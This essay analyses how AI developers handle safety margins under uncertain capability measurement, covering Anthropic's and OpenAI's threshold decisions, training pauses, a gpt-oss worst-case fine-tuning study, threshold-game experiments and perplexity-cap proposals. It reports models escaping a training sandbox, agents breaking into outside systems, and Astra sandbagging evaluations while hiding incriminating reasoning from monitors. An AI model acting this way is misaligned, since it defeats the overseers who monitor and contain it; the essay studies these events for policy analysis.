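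The two releases support the premise that developers keep a margin partly because measurement is inexact. Both involved Anthropic and the same type of danger, and the company added safeguards when it could no longer rule the danger out. But Opus 4 was also a newer model, and Anthropic wanted to develop and test the safeguards before it needed them. Its policy also required safeguards in doubtful cases, so a less willing company with the same policy would have had to add them too.

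Anthropic had kept open the option of removing the ASL-3 protections, but in February 2026 it was still using and improving them, and its quick biology tests had become less able to show that a model was safe. The case shows what one developer did under uncertainty, but not what Anthropic would have done with a clear margin below the danger threshold, because no test ever established one.

A reader of the critical forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how the company distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases. But if a company has not acknowledged that a model reached the threshold, it can withdraw the safeguards later without changing its policy, and it can argue that promises that depend on confirmation do not yet apply.

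### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

In 2025, OpenAI "treated" ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, and in February 2026 it treated another model as having High cyber capability. The word "treated" suggests that OpenAI had not determined whether either model had reached that level. OpenAI was open about its uncertainty with Astra, and tightened security because it could not rule out Critical capability.

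OpenAI's framework does not require safeguards when a result is merely unclear, although Axios described the slowdown on Astra as required by the framework. Astra is therefore better evidence of voluntary caution than Opus 4 is. OpenAI also had another reason to be careful, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. A high rating can also be good publicity, because customers take it as a sign that the model is powerful.

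OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before announcing the rating. OpenAI seems to have waited for safeguards more than for a final measurement.

Some of those safeguards had measurable effects. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into off-limits systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

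However, OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. So OpenAI became more certain about Astra's cyber capability just as one of its methods for checking such results became less reliable. This weakens the premise that measurement is becoming more precise and supports the premise that a margin protects against dangers the test doesn't cover.

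### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. The model found a gap in the system that filters internet address lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

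OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and the company fixed them.

OpenAI paused because it had seen its containment fail, not because of a capability test, so the case offers little evidence about how developers respond to an uncertain reading. It does support the premise about dangers that the measurement doesn't cover, because even a perfect test of the model's abilities would not have revealed the gap in the filter.

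The break-out exercise also partly supports the rival view. It was a better measurement of containment, and OpenAI used it both to repair its defences and to resume work. Outsiders can't tell how much the repairs improved safety. Reuters also reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

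OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers and experts to slow down, though not from President Trump, who said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes other pressures that already existed in the summer. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to help create a way to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for care could have helped them more than a few weeks of training.

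Anthropic's pause shows how hard it is to study such decisions from outside. In mid-August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

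After OpenAI's earlier pause, in the summer, its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress" (quoted by SmarterX). A more precise test raises confidence even if the danger has not fallen and the test shares a bias with the old one. A company that follows Altman's rule will then speed up.

### The fine-tuning study behind gpt-oss

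In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall weights that people have copied, so it has to judge the danger before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

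The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Playing this role, they did the following:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none.
2. To increase its biological ability, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialised data. Some of this data consisted of laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
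3. To increase its cyber ability, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, with a browser and standard attack tools.

They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

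The cyber training barely helped. Without hints, every model failed every exercise on a simulated network. The researchers estimated that solving three quarters of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

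The improvement here mainly reduced bias rather than improving precision. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. Testing only the released version would have given a precise but badly misleading result. OpenAI looked for this error and corrected it before comparing the model with the threshold, as supporters of better measurement hope developers will. It then used the result to support releasing the model, as we would expect if developers use spare safety margin to increase capability.

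The conclusion depends on the accuracy of o3's rating. If o3 was closer to the threshold than OpenAI thought, so was gpt-oss. OpenAI published no figure for the distance. By July, it was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have underestimated the danger. Their training data were limited and included no examples of unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and some results were uncertain by several points. They warn that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical capability in small steps, none of which looked dangerous alone. Attackers will also have better training methods in future, and the weights will still be available.

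The study doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the result had been worse. The company was already preparing to release the model when the study began. It may also have wanted to compete with DeepSeek and other developers of open models.

### Shorter tests in 2025

OpenAI reportedly gave outside testers little time with o3, the model it later used as a baseline. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of safety testing, while o3's testers had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

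OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts could be true. If software can run as many tests in a week as people once ran in six months, the results are no noisier than before and OpenAI saves about 25 weeks. The company would then have used a gain in measurement to move faster. But automated tests do not necessarily replace skilled people who look for better ways to draw out a model's ability. METR had tested o3 for OpenAI, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had used only simple tools and that more effort would probably raise the scores. Rushed tests like these underestimate a model's ability, and repeating them automatically would not correct the error.

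The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older and less capable models to test for worst-case misuse. The gpt-oss study later filled this gap for one model. The press accounts don't include the scatter or bias of the old or new tests, so readers can't tell how much of the saved time came from better methods.

### Anthropic's new policy of February 2026

Anthropic also responded to unclear measurements by dropping its commitment to pause alone. It explained that its tests were unclear and that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about AI safety. As evidence that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone, it cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

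Anthropic decided to publish regular risk reports and a set of goals that it calls nonbinding and will grade itself on. It could have kept the old structure and defined the safeguards for its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the risk reports with nearly full access, although this requirement did not yet apply to Anthropic's models at the time.

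The obvious objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors keep going, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice. Critics had already accused the company in May 2025 of changing an earlier commitment. Adler's demand for predictable pacing, made about the pauses of 2026, also applies here. Anthropic can answer that a promise it cannot keep protects nobody. Still, outsiders now get more information about the risk but less assurance about what the company will do.

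Uncertainty about biology tests led Anthropic to add safeguards to a model, but the same uncertainty later helped it justify a weaker policy. This case weakens the premise that inexact measurement leads developers to keep a safety margin, and it supports the rival view that vague results make a limit hard to defend. Measurement only partly explains the weaker policy, because Anthropic would have faced the same competitors and expensive requirements even with perfect tests.

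### Whether Claude Mythos Preview crossed the research threshold

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one of its thresholds was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the observed boost, or about 40 times their normal productivity, to double the overall pace.

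Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Its calculation starts from

progress in methods = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how many times faster the staff work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If L is 4 and computing power stays the same, methods improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood assumes that better methods account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, which faster staff do not affect. The overall pace is then

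2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

which is close to the threshold of 2. On these assumptions, staff would need to work only about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace.

Redwood also considers exponents for L as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent for L | Overall pace if staff are 4 times as fast | Overall pace if staff are 1.55 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double the pace |
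|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 times |

If staff really were four times as fast, Mythos Preview could have been above or below the threshold. Anthropic's figure of 40 would need an exponent of about 0.25, a little below Redwood's range. Redwood suspects that Anthropic relies on an unpublished model, or that the poll does not measure speed in this sense.

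The second possibility matters because "four times as productive" can mean several things. It might mean that a researcher does every part of the job, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Or it might mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, though the researcher would not have attempted some of them without it. Only the first meaning fits the formula. Redwood guesses, with little confidence, that staff were about 1.55 times as fast.

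METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic thinks the amount of code almost certainly overstates the gain.

Anthropic's main argument, which did not depend on the poll, was that staff who used Mythos Preview every day did not find it close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company also said that human research explained the model's unusually large gain in capability, and that any AI contribution would have come from earlier models. Redwood Research calls the last point backward, because if weaker models had sped up research, a stronger one should do so even more.

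Anthropic was at least as uncertain about Mythos Preview as it had been about Opus 4, but this time it decided in its own favour and kept using the model in its research. By then it had replaced the policy that required it to prove a model was well below a threshold. The change suggests that the burden of proof affects a developer's behaviour more than uncertainty does. Anthropic may still have been right, because Redwood's guess for staff speed implies an overall speedup of only about 1.2x.

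Outsiders have little chance of settling such disputes from public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, notes that the company's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, and other researchers cannot repeat the review without the same access.

### Where the slack went

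Strictly speaking, only a better test creates slack, but the table also includes cases where a developer gained room to act because of a favourable result or a changed rule.

| What the developer gained or did | Case | State of the measurement | What it implies for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI releases gpt-oss | Improved, and below the threshold | Supports the premise that slack goes to capability |
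| Capability | Anthropic keeps using Mythos Preview in research | Unclear | Weakens the premise that uncertainty leads to a margin |
| Speed | OpenAI shortens tests | Faster, with unknown accuracy | Supports the premises about competition and speed, if the press reports are right |
| Lighter safeguards | Anthropic releases Sonnet 3.7 under baseline protections | Clear, and below the threshold | Supports the premise that uncertainty leads to a margin, when compared with Opus 4 |
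| Lighter commitments | Anthropic rewrites its policy | Unclear | Weakens the premise that uncertainty leads to a margin |
| Safety work | OpenAI strengthens Astra's safeguards | Unclear, then above the threshold | Supports the premise that uncertainty leads to a margin |
| Safety work | OpenAI pauses training in September 2026 | No capability test involved | Supports the premise that tests miss some dangers |
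| Unused, because no slack appeared | Anthropic protects Opus 4; OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High | Unclear | Supports the premise that uncertainty leads to a margin |

The premise that developers keep a margin when they are uncertain has the most support, though two of Anthropic's decisions count against it. There is much less evidence about what developers do with slack, mainly the gpt-oss case and the disputed reports about shorter tests. OpenAI did not publish the size of its margin before and after in either case. The sample is also biased, since companies announce pauses and new safeguards but have little reason to announce that they have moved closer to a threshold.

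None of the studies and reviews of these cases separates the effect of measurement precision from the effects of competition and cost. A company that releases a model sooner after a better test might have done so anyway because a competitor was catching up or its safeguards had become cheaper.

### Data that would isolate the effect of precision

To measure the effect, an outside body would need to know each developer's margin before the developer tests a model. The developer would give that body the exact wording of its threshold, the test's standard deviation, the chance of error it accepts, and the reading at which it will apply safeguards. After the test, the developer would report the actual reading, what it did and when, and any staff or computing power it moved. The records would have to cover successive models, including those used only internally. If the developer reworded a threshold,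 the outside body would score the earlier models under both versions.

The best comparison is between the test results at which developers start safeguards. A model's capability tends to rise in several areas at once, but a developer can choose a separate starting point for each danger. Competition and general costs should affect all the starting points, while a better biology test should mainly affect the one for biology.

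Suppose a biology test improves as in the worked example, freeing 11.5 points of slack, while the cyber test stays the same. Over the next year, the developer raises its starting point by 9 points in biology and 3 in cyber. The 3-point rise in cyber is an estimate of how much competition and cost would have raised the biology starting point anyway. That leaves 6 points in biology as the effect of precision, or about 52 percent of the slack.

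With an unnoticed bias of 5 points, a developer could use about 70 percent of the slack, or 8 points, before becoming less safe than with the old test. The move due to precision alone would therefore leave this developer safer, but the full move of 9 points would not. An observer who saw only the total would blame the better test for danger partly caused by competition.

As the third premise holds, competition may also push developers to use up a margin once a precise test shows they don't need it. An observer could check this by comparing how much of their margin developers use just after a competitor releases a stronger model with how much they use in calmer periods.

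Developers may also pay for a better test because they already plan to move closer to the threshold, as many reactor operators did when they bought flow meters. An outside evaluator could avoid this problem by choosing at random which thresholds get the better test first. Three developers with three thresholds each make nine developer-threshold pairs. If four pairs got the new test early and had the four largest increases, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 126. The result would not be quite that clear, because developers watch one another and some costs are specific to one danger.

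## Whether a precise shared limit restrains competing developers

A developer gains little by staying well below a danger threshold if its competitors move closer to it. Several developers might hold back if each could see that the others were doing so, and a more precise test would help them see it.

Suppose two developers agree to keep their models below 100 on the invented scale, and each will honour the agreement only while it believes the other does. With the old test, a model has to read above 116.4 before anyone can show that it is over the limit. Either company could therefore build well past 100 and attribute the excess to measurement error, and each knows this about the other. With the new test, the cutoff falls to 104.9, which leaves much less room for cheating and suspicion. On this argument, competitors cannot keep a vague limit for long, because an honest company can't tell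 whether its restraint is only helping a competitor that cheats.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

In an experiment published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a related idea using games about climate agreements. Groups usually avoided a catastrophe even when they did not know how much damage it would do, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much effort it would take to prevent it.

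Their second experiment, published in 2014, varied the uncertainty about the threshold in steps. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Each group of ten players had to buy enough poker chips between them to reach the threshold and prevent the catastrophe, in which every player lost €15. Every player had €11 to spend and another €20 at stake. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and each chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

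Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Forty others knew only the range from which it would come.

| Threshold | Expected loss to a player who holds back one €1 chip | Groups that avoided the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.75 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.15 | 0% |

The middle column, calculated from the payoffs, explains most of this pattern. Suppose the group is on course to buy exactly 150 chips. A player who holds back a €1 chip saves €0.95, since the chip would have paid back €0.05. If the threshold is known to be 150, holding back causes the catastrophe and the player loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the odds by only about 1 in 100, an expected loss of about €0.15, so the player gains by holding back. Every player has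 the same reason to hold back, and the group fails. The expected loss outweighs the saving only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

Estimates of the harm from AI are very uncertain, but the 2012 result suggests that developers could cooperate on a shared limit without knowing the size of the harm, as long as they knew where the danger began.

The 2014 result is less encouraging, because narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 produced no successful groups. Every improvement in a test gives each developer some room to operate closer to the threshold, but an improvement that leaves the test far from exact might not help developers cooperate.

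Hurlstone and colleagues ran a more realistic version, in which some groups started out very uncertain and learned more halfway through. They put 240 people in groups of six and gave each person $40 and ten rounds in which to contribute. A group that fell short of the threshold lost 90 percent of the money it had left. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help. A range of $108 to $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less common, but not reliably. When the warning came, groups that had begun badly had only five rounds left to catch up.

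Other experiments have also generally found that people cooperate less when they do not know the threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews several of them and finds mixed results on whether knowing the probabilities of the possible thresholds helps.

The players in these games did not have to punish anyone, because the catastrophe itself was the penalty. An agreed limit on AI can be exact and still lack a built-in penalty. If developers agree on a limit of 100, but the real danger might begin anywhere between 80 and 150, a company that goes to 101 adds very little to its own danger and gets ahead of its competitors. It is in the same position as the player who holds back one chip. The agreement then needs some other penalty, such as a fine. A precise test makes it easier to prove that a company broke the limit, but someone still has to impose the penalty.

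### Models in which information raises risk

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level.

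A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can see exactly how much safety it can afford. Call its safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − lead, and that is also the runner-up's chance of a safe victory. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader therefore stays ahead only if s − lead is no more than (1 − e) × s, which means

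s ≤ lead / e

In a close race, the leader takes almost no precautions. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, cannot adjust to a narrow lead in this way, so they choose their safety level for an average race. For two teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the equations give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know both capabilities |
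|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is also 67 percent if each team knows only its own capability, so a private test does as much harm as a public ranking.

The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so it cannot show whether information would help them keep one. The model also has no danger threshold, and its information is about who is ahead. It does show that information can be harmful without anyone misreading it.

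*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, analyses a race between states for a risky technology. It finds that technical progress on safety can raise the risk through a form of risk compensation, because a competitor has less to lose by rushing if the technology is safer.

Safety research can increase the total danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country that is behind would have a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leader if it dropped its precautions, and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Its loss from a disaster would be three times the value of overtaking the leader. If that value is 1, the expected gain from dropping precautions is 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.1, so the country keeps them. Safety research then halves the chance of disaster to 5 percent. The expected gain becomes 0.2 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.05, and the country drops its precautions.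 The danger from this country has risen from nothing to 5 percent because the technology became safer. If the country had already dropped its precautions, the same research would have halved the danger.

### How people behave in a race

Models of this kind assume that competitors calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead studied the choices of 338 human participants from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

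The more often players chose Unsafe, the higher their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that the players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their remaining results are exploratory.

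The clearest pattern was that players' odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, it disappeared or reversed.

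The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea that people take more risks when they learn they are behind, and better support to the idea that they are more careful when they can see a competitor being careful. This suggests that what developers disclose matters. Evidence that a competitor has kept its safeguards could encourage restraint, while a capability score mainly shows who is ahead. In the game, though, players bore the risks they took, whereas an AI accident could harm many people outside the company.

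### OpenAI's proposal

The shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would rest partly on perplexity. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model works through a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

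loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent probability would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction. OpenAI publishes the loss, which it calls log-perplexity.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the mathematics model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

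In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

Capability indices do not show the same break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly be an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI had little data to test on.

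### Turning assurance into permission

A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would be relative to human ability. They would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, provided developers could show sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the example that a limit might be lifted if there were a better tool than today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

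OpenAI's proposal would explicitly permit more capable models as assurance improves. In the margin formula, developers use slack by moving closer to the limit, L, whereas this proposal would raise L. Raising L can be reasonable if the safeguards have improved, but the result depends on how much capability rises and whether the evidence is accurate.

Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of a model's dangerous actions, and developers agree that they may build more capable models once it misses only 1 percent. If the new models attempt ten times as many dangerous actions, the same number get through as before, and developers have used the whole safety gain to increase capability. Now suppose the tests understate the monitor's miss rate by 4 percentage points. The true rates are then 14 and 5 percent, and 3.6 times as many dangerous actions get through with the new models as with the old one.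 The unnoticed bias in the worked example had the same effect.

OpenAI's plan is still better than making the same trade without stating it, because models are becoming more capable anyway and a public rule would at least require evidence first. OpenAI also addresses the third premise, arguing that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. It says its training pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

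However, Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh for an opening proposal, but the threshold experiments suggest that the missing details matter, since players who knew only roughly where the threshold was did not cooperate for long enough to avoid it.

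A series of intermediate limits might help restrain AI developers. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Manfred Milinski and others in which groups had to reach an intermediate target halfway through a game. This modestly increased their chance of reaching the final target, though everyone in that experiment knew the final threshold from the start.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it covers only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code, which can make it far more capable with almost no change in loss.

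*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The figures are scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

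Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. This is a serious problem for a safety limit based on loss, because a developer needs an upper bound to rule out a dangerous capability. Loss can therefore be very precise without being a valid measure of danger.

Training compute has the same weakness. According to Faisal, Anthropic also disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. The threshold in California's law would have missed these models.

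A company could also manipulate its loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as one appears in the test, so it complies with any limit.

Auditors would easily notice that trick, but a smaller distortion could also work. Suppose a company trains its model to assign one token in every hundred a probability of 0.01 percent instead of 90 percent. This adds about 0.09 to the average loss, so a model whose true loss is 0.70 would score 0.79. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured, that would hide about seven months of progress.

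Some cases would be hard to classify. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company switches to predicting several tokens at once, or trains on data that makes its predictions worse in a way that is hard to undo. The company might have good technical reasons for either change.

### What a cap on perplexity would leave free

If developers could no longer improve pretraining, they would probably put more work into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap could lead them to build smaller pretrained models and optimise them more heavily, which could be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Kaplan's further concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

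Larsen and colleagues call the resulting store of unused methods an overhang. A company that breaks the agreement, or anyone who steals the methods, could use them to catch up very quickly. The problem is greater if developers expect the limit to loosen, because they then have a reason to prepare. Models might stay below the limit for a year and then make most of a year's progress in the first training run after it rises.

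Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap would leave untouched. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well each underlying pretrained model predicted text that was too recent to have been in its training data, and adjusted the results for differences in tokens. The next step was to fit a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and its release date:

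score = a − b × loss + c × years

The constant c, which is how fast scores rise when loss stays the same, was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was about the same for web text, code and other data.

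If this holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would shift effort to methods the cap does not cover. However, those methods may run out of easy gains without better pretrained models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

A fixed perplexity limit would therefore become less safe over time. Suppose companies set the limit at a level where the best models are 14 points below some danger threshold. If models gain 6.9 points a year, they would reach the threshold in about two years without breaking the limit, and the companies' measurements would correctly show compliance.

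Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having because a slowdown gives people more time to work on safety, even if developers later make up some of the lost progress. They expect that outsiders would notice the worst manipulation and that companies could then improve the rule. They would prefer a version that also restricts research into better pretraining methods.

Kaplan suggests replacing the single number with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. These come closer to measuring the danger but are less exact, as METR's wide interval for the pace at Anthropic illustrates. Companies would have more room to argue about whether somebody had broken the agreement, which is the problem a simple number was supposed to solve.

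Developers could combine the two approaches by agreeing to stop at whichever limit they reach first. Perplexity would be hard to dispute, and the other measurements would catch models like o3.

### What outside auditors could check

Altman has linked perplexity to the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies made voluntary commitments, including to set safety standards. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so it is not yet clear what the auditors will have to examine.

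Perplexity would be easy to measure. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily put together a shared set of test data. The auditors would have to keep it secret, since a company that trained on it would get a misleading score, and they should measure loss per character so that differences in tokenization do not affect the results. They would need much more access to measure the other quantities.

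| What the company has to show | What auditors would need | What they might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its model's loss is not below the limit | The pretrained model, including unreleased versions, and secret test data | A model the company did not disclose |
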